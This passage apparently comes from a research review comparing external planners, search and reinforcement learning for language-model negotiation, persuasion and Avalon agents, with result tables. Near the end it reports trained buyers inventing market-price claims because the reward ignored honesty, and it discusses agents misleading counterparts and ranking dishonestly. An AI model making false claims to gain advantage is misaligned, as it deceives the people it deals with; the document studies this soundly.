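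*A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) returns to search with a program called NRPA-GD. The program gives each dialogue act a weight and simulates whole conversations, with a language model on both sides. After each conversation, it raises the weights of the acts in the best conversation so far and lowers the others. For example, a buyer with 11 equally weighted acts picks each one 9 percent of the time. If one of them appears in the best conversation, a single update with a step size of 1 raises its probability to 21 percent. A two-level version runs this process repeatedly inside a larger search of the same kind.

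On the charity task, a ChatGPT judge preferred the one-level version, which searched for 239 seconds, to plain ChatGPT 69 percent of the time. The two-level version reached 77 percent but searched for 1,039 seconds. The same researchers compared planners for a buyer in secondhand sales. Their price score is 0 at the seller's target price and 1 at the buyer's, and a failed negotiation also counts as 0. The last column shows the score per deal, which is the average score divided by the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

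| Buyer's planner | Deals reached | Average price score | Price score per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| PPDPP, trained planner | 61% | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| DPDP, trained planner only | 74% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| DPDP, tree search only | 97% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| NRPA-GD, one level | 100% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| NRPA-GD, two levels | 100% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Without the planner, this buyer loses most of its deals. But more search didn't always lead to better prices. DPDP, which can use either a trained planner or tree search, closed more deals with search but paid more for them. The two-level version of NRPA-GD settled faster than the one-level version and paid more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a reward of 1 for a successful conversation, minus a small penalty for each turn. If the bargaining runs used the same reward, a deeper search would favor quick deals over cheap ones.

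The tests also gave search an advantage it wouldn't have with people. The dialogue system and its counterpart ran on the same language models, so the search could test moves on a simulation very close to the actual counterpart. The opponent model's error, discussed in the previous section, was probably near its minimum.

### An adviser trained on whole conversations

Wang, Li and colleagues built *EPO*, an adviser that gives the speaker up to ten words of free-text advice per turn. It doesn't simulate the other participant during use, but in training, pairs of advised speakers practice with each other. The researchers tested it in SOTOPIA, a collection of role-played social situations. Each participant has a private goal, and a GPT-4o judge scores how fully they achieve it on a scale from 0 to 10. The scores below are for the hard situations, with GPT-4o as the speaker.

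| Source of the strategy | Goal score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o reasons before each reply | 6.39 |
| GPT-4o as a separate adviser | 6.73 |
| Llama3-8B adviser, untrained | 6.50 |
| Llama3-8B adviser, trained to imitate examples | 6.76 |
| Llama3-8B adviser, reinforcement learning on the final score | 6.95 |
| The same, with credit for the most important advice | 7.20 |
| The same, with repeated self-play | 7.78 |

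Removing the trained planner lowers the score by 1.51 points, but most of that difference comes from the planner's training. An untrained Llama3-8B planner adds only 0.23 points, and training it adds the other 1.28. The same training might have helped a single model just as much. In the closest comparison, the researchers trained one Llama3-8B model by imitation to write both the strategy and the message. It scored 6.65, while an imitation-trained planner working with the far more capable GPT-4o scored 6.76. They didn't make this comparison with reinforcement learning, which produced the planner's largest gains.

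PPDPP scored 6.09 in the same situations, lower than the speaker with no planner. This is weak evidence about trained planners in general, because in this test PPDPP could choose only among five broad action types, such as speaking or leaving.

*EPO*'s main score also comes from conversations in which both speakers had the adviser. When only one GPT-4o speaker had it, that speaker achieved less of its goal than its unadvised partner did, especially in competitive situations such as negotiation. The researchers suggest that the advised speaker's messages revealed its strategy, which the partner then exploited. The adviser therefore improved joint results, but there is little evidence that it made a speaker better at bargaining.

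### Search as a source of training data

Developers can also use a planner only during training. *A Dual-Mind Framework for Strategic and Expressive Negotiation Agent* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adapted GDP-Zero's tree search to produce training examples for a small negotiator. At each turn of a practice conversation, the act with the highest estimated value and its best message became the preferred example, and acts that the search explored but did not choose became rejected examples. The researchers used these examples to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred message more likely relative to the rejected one. This is one round of the search-and-train loop described in the previous section. After training, the negotiator does not run the search.

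In secondhand sales, the resulting system reached a deal 84 percent of the time, with an average price score of 0.54. GDP-Zero, which searches during the conversation, reached a deal 44 percent of the time and scored 0.24. GPT-4o-mini without a planner reached a deal 48 percent of the time and scored 0.21. So a small model can learn at least some of what a search finds, without having to search in every conversation.

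How much it absorbed is less clear, because the system has a second stage. Several language-model critics assess each draft. If most reject it, a moderator summarizes their objections and the negotiator rewrites the message. This stage works on wording and doesn't search for a strategy, but it may account for part of the improvement over GDP-Zero. It also means the finished system is not quite a single model.

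### Search without language-model calls

Search in conversation is slow mainly because a language model has to write every simulated reply. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CUP, a system that avoids this while helping a user find a product or film among 300 candidates. CUP plans which question to ask next and when to recommend something. It keeps a probability for each candidate and favors questions that should reduce its uncertainty most. If all 300 are equally likely, a question that splits them into four equal groups leaves 75. Four such questions would leave about one candidate, which CUP could recommend on the fifth and final turn.

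CUP simulates an answer by looking up a candidate's attributes in a table. The language model only proposes questions and writes the chosen message, which takes about 2.5 to 2.8 calls per turn however long the search runs. Increasing the number of simulations from 10 to 100 raised search time from 4.0 to 4.6 seconds per turn for films and from 8.9 to 10.2 seconds for home goods.

Planning greatly improved CUP's results on beauty products. It found the right item in 82.1 percent of conversations, compared with 53.4 percent when it picked questions at random. Picking the most informative question without looking further ahead gave 65.2 percent, so looking several turns ahead added about 17 points. A version of GDP-Zero's search reached 49.5 percent with the same language model. CUP's table was separate from the language model that played the user in the tests, so CUP could not try out questions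 on that model beforehand.

CUP's efficiency depends on its task. Its user wants the system to succeed, and the item the user has in mind determines the answer to a question about brand or color. A seller's reaction to a low offer cannot be looked up in a table. A bargaining planner could be similarly efficient only if it used a fixed rule for how sellers respond, as the solvers in the first section do.

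### Planners for weaker models

Most of these planners worked with models much weaker than today's. Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, GDP-Zero used gpt-3.5-turbo, and the strongest dialogue model in *EPO* was GPT-4o. CUP's three base models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Even *UP-NRPA* (2026), a successor to NRPA-GD that adds a profile of each user, used Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini. A planner that helps a model too weak to close a simple sale may add nothing to a model that already bargains well.

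The results suggest that planners may help stronger models less. CUP succeeded with beauty products about 82 to 83 percent of the time whichever base model it used. NRPA-GD with two-level search had a price score of 0.63 using a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.64 using GPT-4o-mini. If a planner brings different models to roughly the same level, the better ones gain less from it. But these models span a narrow range, and a stronger model might propose better moves for the planner to search.

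The comparisons with plain prompting also don't meet the first section's requirement that both sides use similar amounts of computation. GDP-Zero and NRPA-GD took minutes to produce a reply, while the model without a planner produced each reply in a single attempt. The evaluation of GRAIL, a hybrid system for the hidden-role game Avalon, came closer to a fair test because it compared GRAIL with reasoning models.

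## Controlled comparisons of reasoning models with and without a planner

The most direct test of whether a planner is redundant is to add one to a reasoning model and see whether the model does better. In bargaining, Liu, Wang and colleagues came closest to doing this. They compared their search-based bargainer, which simulates five candidate messages at each turn, against the same language models working alone, with built-in reasoning (thinking mode) on or off.

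### Search against built-in thinking

In the price game, an item cost the seller 43 and the buyer could pay at most 63, so the surplus was 20. The system always moved second, which is the weaker position. Its counterpart was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which kept a record of all earlier negotiations. The table shows the average gain over the plain model across ten runs.

| Method | Qwen3 as buyer | Qwen3 as seller | Claude Sonnet 4 as buyer | Claude Sonnet 4 as seller |
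|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode | −0.42 ± 0.94 | +11.18 ± 2.00 | +2.02 ± 1.39 | −1.47 ± 2.05 |
| A judge model picks a draft, no simulation | +4.06 ± 1.62 | +18.10 ± 1.97 | +0.68 ± 1.56 | +2.06 ± 1.75 |
| The whole search in one query | +2.58 ± 1.65 | +11.12 ± 2.01 | +0.04 ± 2.05 | +1.36 ± 1.54 |
| External search, drafts sampled independently | +1.60 ± 1.49 | +11.62 ± 1.93 | −1.16 ± 0.98 | +2.78 ± 1.67 |
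| External search, drafts from five strategies | +10.04 ± 2.03 | +18.54 ± 2.46 | +3.02 ± 1.51 | +2.80 ± 2.06 |

The paper doesn't give a unit for these gains. They are most likely percentage points of the surplus, because the paper's graphs divide rewards by the surplus of 20. If they were raw money, search would have raised Qwen3's earnings as a seller by 18.54 out of a possible 20, so Qwen3 without search would have had to earn almost nothing. If the gains are percentage points, Qwen3's gain of 10.04 as a buyer is about 2 units of money per negotiation.

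Thinking didn't help Qwen3 as a buyer, while search clearly did. The case for search is weaker with Claude as the buyer, because the gains from thinking and search were close and their margins of error overlapped. The researchers also ran a trading game in which each side starts with mostly the goods that the other values more. Across both games, search had a higher average than thinking mode in all eight comparisons, and the margins of error didn't overlap in six. But when Claude moved first in the trading game, thinking gained 27.45 and search gained 30.65, so thinking alone achieved about nine-tenths of the gain from search.

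How the system drafts its candidates matters as much as the simulation. When the researchers kept the simulations but had the model draft five messages independently, without first listing five different strategies, Qwen3's gain as a buyer fell from 10.04 to 1.60. The independent drafts were more alike, so the search had fewer distinct options. When Qwen3 was the seller, a judge model that picked a draft without simulations did almost as well as the full search. Much of the benefit therefore comes from considering several distinct strategies, which a single model could learn to do.

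This experiment has some advantages over the planner studies in the previous section. The simulator was usually a different model from the counterpart, so the system couldn't rehearse against a copy of it. As the record of past negotiations grew, the system more often picked the same candidate it would have picked by simulating against the actual counterpart. The prompts contain the rules of the game but little advice on how to bargain. Search kept its lead when the seller's cost changed from one negotiation to the next, so the lead can't be explained by memorizing one good price alone.

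The results show that search usually helps more than thinking mode, but not how much search adds when thinking mode is already on, because they don't include a model using both.

### The whole search in one query

Liu, Wang and colleagues also had one model carry out the whole search in a single query, playing both sides of every simulated negotiation. If a reasoning model could do the planner's work in its own chain of thought, this single-query search should have performed nearly as well as the external one.

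The single query did worse in 17 of 18 comparisons, all except Llama moving second in the trading game. Twelve of the 18 covered Qwen3, Claude and Llama 3.3 in both games, and the other six covered Gemini bargaining over a price with other counterparts. In three cases, the single query also did worse than the plain model, with a loss of 11.15 for Claude moving second in the trading game.

The gap between the single query and the external search wasn't always large. When Gemini bought from a Llama seller, the single query gained 5.41 and the external search 5.56. With a Claude seller, the gains were 5.53 and 6.94. So at least one model could do most of a useful search in its own reasoning, though not reliably, since with Gemini as the seller, the single query got less than half of the external search's gain on average.

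Several differences between the two versions could explain the rest of the gap:

- **Computation.** The external search makes far more model calls, as noted earlier.
- **Private information.** The external opponent model sees the negotiation but not the buyer's private limit. In the single query, the model playing the seller also knows that limit, and this may influence the replies it imagines.
- **Optimism.** Only the external opponent model had the instruction to predict favorable outcomes when uncertain. The instructions for simulating inside one query asked just for realistic replies.

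Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that these models learned to reason mainly on mathematics and programming, which don't require thinking about what another party will do. If so, the weakness comes from this kind of training rather than from a limit of single models in general, and training on whole negotiations might remove it.

### What the search costs

With four candidates, the external search used about 9 times as many tokens as plain Qwen3 and 13 times as many as plain Claude. With ten candidates, it used about 23 and 26 times as many. Qwen3's measured gain in this test was no higher with ten candidates (10.07) than with four (10.67), so most of the benefit came from the first few. The simulations can run at the same time, which limits the delay but doesn't reduce the number of tokens used.

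The researchers report no token count for thinking mode, so their comparison doesn't meet the requirement of similar computation. But letting the model think longer might not close the gap. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models and found that extra computation at inference time didn't reliably improve bargaining results. The version with independently drafted messages is consistent with this, since it also simulated five candidates to the end but gained Qwen3 very little as a buyer. How the computation is used seems to matter more than the amount.

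### Tracking liars in Avalon

GRAIL needs less computation than the reasoning models it competes with, because its planner is a probability calculation. It plays a six-player version of Avalon with four good and two evil players. Only the evil players know who is on which side. In each round, a leader proposes a party for a quest, and the players discuss it and vote. If they approve the party, its members vote secretly on the quest, which fails if any of them votes against it. The good team wins after three successful quests. The evil team wins if three quests fail or if the players reject five parties in a row.

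*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates social deduction with a small puzzle. Two of five players are evil. A party of Alice and Bob fails, and so does a party of Carol and Dave. Each failed party must contain an evil player, so both evil players are among those four, and the fifth player, Eve, must be good. Versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters failed to work this out.

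GRAIL uses a factor graph for such deductions, a network that links unknown facts to the rules and probabilities that constrain them. The unknown facts are the players' roles, and one rule is that exactly two players are evil. A small neural network estimates how likely each player is to be evil from the parties, votes and quest results so far. GRAIL uses its language model, GPT-4.1, only to judge from the discussion whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. A "rise" moves that player's starting probability of being evil from 0.5 to, for example, 0.6. The graph then combines all the evidence.

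A hand-written rule turns these probabilities into moves. After the first round, GRAIL approves a party only if every member is more likely to be good than evil, and as leader it proposes the players it rates most likely to be good. GPT-4.1 writes the messages.

Each game had four identical good agents play against two identical evil agents, with 20 games per pairing. ReCon is an earlier agent that prompts an ordinary language model several times per turn. The figures are the good team's win rates.

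| Good team | Against random play | Against ReCon | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against o4-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% | 71% |
| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 38% |

The paper reports an average of 40 percent for o4-mini, but its four results average 37.5 percent. GRAIL won 60 of its 80 games and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest reasoning model, won 57. That three-game difference could easily be due to chance, so GRAIL performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1 but not measurably better. GRAIL won 30 more games than o4-mini, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

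GRAIL did this with about 4,000 output tokens per game, while the reasoning agents used about 45,000. Both read roughly the same amount of text. So a planner can be worth having even when it doesn't improve results, because the agent generates much less text. The comparison leaves out the computation used to prepare the planner. The researchers trained its neural network on more than 100,000 games between people, although they later found that 2,500 to 5,000 would have been enough.

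GRAIL and DeepSeek-R1 also used different language models, so it is hard to tell what the graph added. Other tests help show its contribution. GRAIL was tested with Llama 3.1 models of three sizes, and with either the graph or the language model's judgments removed. With the graph alone tracking suspicion, GRAIL still won 75 percent of its games when the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote its messages. With the language model's judgments alone, results dropped sharply as the model got smaller. The full system did better than either part alone. An 8-billion-parameter GRAIL also had a better record than a reasoning agent based on the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

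The planner also made the agent harder to talk into a mistake. When Llama models chose their own moves, the 405-billion-parameter version won less often than the 70-billion one and tended to go along with evil players who asked to join a party. GRAIL's language model can shift a player's starting probability only by a set amount, and requests don't affect its voting rule. Cicero was also hard to persuade because its planner chose the moves.

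These results depend heavily on knowledge of the game. The exact number of liars is public, votes and quest results leave a clear record, and thousands of old games show how liars tend to behave. An agent trying to tell which of its business contacts is lying would have none of this. The reasoning models had only the rules and the conversation to work from, so part of GRAIL's advantage comes from specialist experience rather than better planning.

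### GRAIL with human players

GRAIL then played games with people who didn't know that AI agents were taking part. In each game, two people played the evil side, and one person joined three AI agents on the good side. Each group played one game with GRAIL and one with o4-mini, in random order.

The good team won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL (67 percent) and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (27 percent). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), and a Bayesian analysis estimated a 96.7 percent probability that GRAIL was better. GRAIL was probably better, but 15 games with each are too few to show by how much.

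Voting gives firmer evidence because each game contains many votes. GRAIL was better than o4-mini and the human players at approving all-good parties and rejecting the rest. Participants also rated its suggestions as more helpful than those of o4-mini or the human on the good team.

The human study used o4-mini instead of DeepSeek-R1 because DeepSeek-R1's online service was too slow and unreliable for live play. In the games between AI agents, DeepSeek-R1 had nearly matched GRAIL, while o4-mini had won about half as often. The human study therefore compared GRAIL with a reasoning model it had already beaten easily, and a stronger one might have done as well as GRAIL.

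People were also harder to classify than AI agents. GRAIL still separated good players from evil ones by the end of a game, but with less confidence, and the language model's interpretation of the discussion mattered more. In a more natural setting with fewer hard facts, a system like GRAIL would probably rely on its language model even more.

GRAIL plays only the good side, and its version of the game leaves out special roles such as Merlin, who knows who the evil players are but must hide that knowledge. GRAIL estimates which side other players are on, but not what they believe about GRAIL, which a good liar would need to track. Rahimirad and colleagues also report that GRAIL often failed to explain its reasoning persuasively. The study is therefore evidence that a planner helps to detect deception, but it provides little evidence on whether one helps to deceive or persuade.

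### Keeping a goal while changing tactics

A reasoning model can also fail by sticking to a plan that isn't working. *Hierarchical Agenda Reasoning for Strategic Multi-Turn Dialogue Agents* (2026) introduces StrategicBench, a set of 30 negotiation tasks in the style of teaching materials from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. Reasoning models did better than models trained only to follow instructions, but they failed to revise their strategy in response to what the other side did.

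The proposed remedy, Hierarchical Agenda Reasoning (HAR), separates the agent's goal from its tactics. The goal stays fixed for the whole conversation, but the agent can replace a tactic that fails. The cologne buyer, for example, might aim to pay about $30 and start with a very low offer. If the seller threatened to leave, the buyer would raise its offer or try another argument while still aiming for $30.

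HAR reached agreement more often than instruction-tuned models and prompting methods, and got better outcomes. People also rated its conversations more highly. These gains don't establish that a reasoning model needs an external planner, because HAR wasn't compared with the same reasoning model given an equal amount of computation. HAR also mainly organizes the language model's own reasoning, so it is closer to a better way of planning internally than to a separate program that chooses the moves. However, the 30 tasks cover more varied situations than one price game or Avalon, so the finding that reasoning models don't revise their strategy is less likely to result from one particular set of rules.

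### Planning prompts for newer models

The three studies above don't show whether planners still help more recent models. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a planning harness on negotiation exercises adapted from business-school courses. Before every message, the harness prompts the same model to summarize the offers and infer the other side's priorities, then write a plan for the round. The harness doesn't simulate replies, so it is a much weaker planner than search.

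In one exercise, two copies of a model negotiated a job offer. The score is the joint gain they achieved divided by the largest possible joint gain. Pairs of business-school students averaged 0.874. The last two columns show how many of 20 negotiations ended in a verified agreement.

| Model | Score without harness | Score with harness | Agreements without | Agreements with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
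| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 19 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 0.948 | 20 | 18 |
| Grok-4 | 0.943 | 0.941 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 19 | 18 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 19 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 19 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | 20 | 12 |

The harness made no significant difference to the four models that scored highest without it, but it raised the scores of the other three in the table. Zhu and colleagues conclude that planning aids mainly help weaker models and bring diminishing returns at the frontier. However, Claude Opus 4.5 was a frontier model and gained a lot. GPT-5 scored 0.960 without the harness, so even a perfect planner could have added only 0.04. The exercise may have been too easy to show how much planning helps the best models.

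The scores also leave out negotiations without a verified agreement, which makes the harness look better than it was for some models. If those negotiations count as zero, Grok-3's score falls from 0.81 to 0.72 with the harness instead of rising, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's falls from 0.75 to 0.52. Claude Opus 4.5's still rises, from 0.76 to 0.90. Zero may be too harsh, because an agreement can fail verification when the two sides' final records don't match.

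GPT-5 had more room to improve in a price negotiation with business students. It took about 60 percent of the surplus on average across 68 sessions, half of them with the harness. Its share was somewhat higher with the harness, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). This is better evidence that GPT-5 didn't need the planning prompts, although a study of this size would probably miss a modest benefit.

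Extra planning can also make a model less accurate. In the negotiations over several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated the value of its deals correctly 80 percent of the time without the harness and 57 percent with it. GPT-5.2 got every calculation right either way. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the added notes and plans overload the weaker models.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes similar harm in a matching procedure where participants rank their options and always do best by ranking them honestly. Prompting models to think one step ahead raised their average error from 4.2 to 7.8 percent. Most of the increase came from GPT-4o and Gemma, while Claude and Gemini models hardly changed. Thinking about what follows a rejection probably led the weaker models to try to gain an advantage by ranking dishonestly.

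So weaker models can gain the most from a planner, but they can also lose the most when they have to do the planning themselves. GRAIL avoids this problem because its calculations don't depend on the language model. *BEDA* (2025) takes a similar approach to dialogue. Separate estimators work out what is true and what the other party knows, and their results limit what the language model may say. In a game where one player tries to mislead another, this raised the success rate by up to 20.6 points with the small model GPT-4.1-nano. That improvement over prompting a small model is weak evidence of how much a strong reasoning model would gain.

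### No test yet with the latest models

No published study appears to have added an external planner to one of the strongest models of late 2026 and measured the effect on bargaining, persuasion or deception. The search experiments used 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the human study of GRAIL used o4-mini, also from 2025. *PieArena* used the most recent models of the group, but they too date from 2025, and it tested only planning prompts. The advantage of search over thinking has therefore been found only in an older generation of models, and newer ones may now do as well without search.

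Comparisons outside social interaction have had mixed results. *MAPLE* (2026) gives AI agents that operate phone apps a written playbook of lessons from past attempts. The playbook helped smaller models, but Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash benefited less, and some of their results got worse. *MAPLE* attributes this to these models already exploring and recovering from mistakes well, and to fixed rules holding them back. However, a playbook is a form of memory and doesn't compare possible futures as a search-based planner does.

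*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) tested a search-based planner on tasks where an agent has to call software tools in the right order. The planner had an exact description of what each tool does. Replacing the search with a single planning call to the language model lowered every measure by 4.4 to 16.8 points with two mid-sized models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B. A simpler planner that only worked backward from the goal did about as well as the search on most of the tasks. Search had a clear advantage over it, of 8.9 points, only where one action could undo the conditions that another needed. Bargaining is somewhat similar, because an early offer can rule out a better deal later, but a bargaining planner has no exact description of how the other side will react.

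## Training models to bargain and persuade against simulated counterparts

Practice on whole conversations might teach a model much of what an external planner adds. Several research groups have trained models this way, without a planner. Liu, Chen and colleagues, whose cologne buyer appeared in the first section, explain most fully how this training works.

### From a product listing to a reward

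Each practice negotiation is over a real Amazon product. Both sides see the product's description and list price. The buyer also sees its own budget, and the seller sees its own cost. At every turn the buyer writes a private note, a short message and a formal move. The move can be an offer at a stated price, a rejection, an acceptance of the seller's last price, or a decision to quit. A program deletes the note and passes the rest to the seller, a second language model that replies in the same format. The talks end when the two sides make a deal, when one side quits, or after each side has had six turns. The buyer receives a reward only after the talks end.

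The formal moves let the program determine the result. The program also intercepts any reply in which the seller agrees to a price below its cost. Without this check, the buyer might have learned to confuse the seller into taking a loss instead of learning to bargain.

If the two sides agree on a price P, a buyer with budget B facing a seller with cost C earns

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

If the buyer's budget is $50, the seller's cost is $30 and they agree on a price of $35, the buyer keeps $15 of the $20 surplus, for a reward of 0.75.

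In some negotiations the buyer's budget is below the seller's cost, so no deal can suit both sides. Suppose the budget is $30 and the cost is $40. The seller won't go below $40, so even the cheapest possible deal gives the buyer a reward of (30 − 40)/10, or −1. Liu, Chen and colleagues cap losses at −1, so every deal in these negotiations gives the buyer exactly −1. Quitting is always better because it gives 0.

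The buyer earns no more reward for paying its full budget than for quitting, so it loses nothing by risking a deal at that price. This reward suits a shopper who can easily buy elsewhere, but it encourages an agent to risk losing the deal more than most people would want when they need the item.

### Four phases of learned behavior

The buyer trained for 60 rounds of 512 negotiations, about 31,000 in all. At first its opening offers were close to its budget. Over the first 12 rounds it learned that lower opening offers led to lower prices. Between rounds 12 and 20 its offers were so low that sellers kept refusing, the talks ran longer, and the share ending in a deal fell to its lowest point. Over the next ten rounds the buyer opened slightly higher, and more talks ended in a deal. From round 30 onward it lowered its opening offers again, but about 90 percent of the talks still ended in a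 deal.

Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion, but the evidence is indirect. Low opening offers that had once caused deadlock now led to deals, so something else in the buyer's behavior must have changed. It could have been the size and timing of its later offers as much as its words. Keeping the trained buyer's offers and replacing its messages with plain ones would separate the two explanations, but the researchers didn't run that test.

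### Results against familiar and unfamiliar sellers

The researchers tested the buyer on 128 products that it hadn't seen in training. The standard seller was the model the buyer had trained against. The begging, insulting and unyielding sellers were the same model with an added instruction to plead desperately, to threaten and insult, or to refuse almost every offer. The first three columns of figures show average rewards.

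| Seller | Buyer before training | Buyer after training | GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Deals, trained buyer | Deals, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.013 | 0.766 | 0.402 | 92% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −0.274 | 0.408 | 0.182 | 75% | 91% |
| Begging | −0.017 | 0.695 | 0.380 | 77% | 89% |
| Insulting | −0.158 | 0.499 | 0.126 or 0.227 | 73% | 64% |
| Unyielding | −0.369 | 0.117 | −0.001 or 0.026 | 40% | 7% |

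The paper gives two different scores for GPT-5.4 against the insulting and unyielding sellers, but the trained buyer is well ahead on either.

The GPT-5.4 seller is the most informative test because the trained buyer had never faced that model. The trained buyer and the GPT-5.4 buyer both lost roughly half their reward against it, so the trained buyer kept its relative lead. The trained buyer closed fewer deals than the GPT-5.4 buyer but got much better prices. Dividing each buyer's average reward by the share of talks that ended in a deal gives about 0.54 per deal for the trained buyer and 0.20 for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 buyer would come out ahead overall only if each failed negotiation carried a penalty of about 1.4 times the entire surplus.

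The tests with hostile sellers are weaker evidence of how the buyer would handle new counterparts, because these sellers differ from the training seller mainly in tone. The tests do show that the buyer stayed firm under emotional pressure. It is still unknown how far such results generalize.

Reasoning alone helped GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 reach more deals but didn't get them better prices, which accounted for most of the trained buyer's lead. With the standard seller, switching GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to high reasoning raised its deal rate from 84 to 92 percent but barely changed its share of the surplus in each deal (0.43 to 0.44). DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern.

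However, reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a tougher bargainer. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes training models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed frontier model then restored the number of deals but eroded the gains in surplus. The researchers attribute this to their reward, which didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from accepting a losing deal.

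### A small model in six kinds of negotiation

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, goes beyond haggling over one price. It applies a training method called SocialRL to six tasks, using a model with only 4 billion parameters. As in the cologne experiment, the model receives a reward only at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1.

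In three of the tasks, the reward also takes account of how good a deal was available. If z is the agent's result as a share of the maximum and m is what it would get from a fair and efficient agreement, the reward is

[σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)]

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A result of 0.6 earns 0.54 when the fair agreement would also have given 0.6, but only 0.35 when it would have given 0.8. The model therefore earns less for a result that looks good only because the two sides wanted compatible things.

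The researchers first trained a separate specialist for each task. They then trained a single model on all six, one after another.

| Task | Untrained | Specialist | Single model | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal: divide books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.617 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo: divide camping supplies | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist: price of a secondhand item | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
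| Job Interview: five terms of employment | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.538 | 0.579 | 0.590 |
| Calendar: time of a meeting | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.742 | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| Marketplace: price, as the buyer | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.803 | 0.727 | 0.985 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.613 | 0.708 |

The single model averaged 0.627, about level with GPT-5.2's 0.613. The small model trailed in three tasks and made up the difference mainly in Calendar and Marketplace. Its average is still a large improvement for a model of this size. But GPT-5.5 scored 0.708 without this training, so general progress between model versions can also improve bargaining.

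### Transfer between similar games

Hua and colleagues also tested every specialist on the five tasks it hadn't trained on. Skills carried over mostly between games with the same structure, such as Craigslist and Marketplace, which are both price negotiations. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. Training on Job Interview, which has many terms to trade against each other, brought small gains in four other tasks.

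Training on one task sometimes lowered scores on others. The Calendar specialist's score fell from 0.318 to 0.167 on Craigslist and from 0.479 to 0.311 on Job Interview. The Marketplace specialist, which improved the most of the six on its own task, also fell to 0.371 on Job Interview. If haggling practice had taught a general ability to anticipate other people, it should have helped on Job Interview too.

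The order of training therefore matters when one model has to learn everything. The researchers put Calendar first so that later training could repair the damage it caused, placed the two price games next to each other, and left Job Interview until last because other training tended to weaken performance on it. This order gave an average of 0.627, compared with 0.584 for a random order and 0.562 for an order designed to be bad. An alternative that took less compute was to train one model to imitate all the specialists except the one for CaSiNo, which gave an average of 0.597 after 60 training steps.

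### Changes in how the models bargain

On Craigslist, reinforcement learning failed at first because the untrained buyer almost never made the low opening offers that the reward would have reinforced. It opened below its own target price in only 3 percent of games. Hua and colleagues had to train it on example negotiations first, which raised that share to 71 percent. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 78 percent and made the buyer concede more slowly. The larger model that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained had learned to open low without any examples.

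In one pair of negotiations, the listing price was $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, turned down $250, and settled at $190.

The buyer also revealed its private target price less often, in 53 percent of its Craigslist messages before training and 1 percent after training on examples. References to market prices rose from 4 to 30 percent of messages, although the buyer had no information about comparable sales. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that some of these references were invented and consider this a fault. The reward depended only on the final price, so it did not discourage false claims that got the buyer a better deal.

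Reinforcement learning also made the models' language firmer. Phrases such as "final offer" appeared in 3 percent of the untrained model's Craigslist messages and 23 percent of the trained model's. In the job interviews, the share rose from 2 to 43 percent. The trained models often stayed courteous while refusing.

The trained models deliberated less in private. Across the four tasks the researchers analyzed for this, the models wrote much less per turn in total, while their messages to the counterpart got longer. Their better results therefore didn't come from writing out longer plans. If they plan at all, they either write short plans or plan in their weights without writing the plan out.

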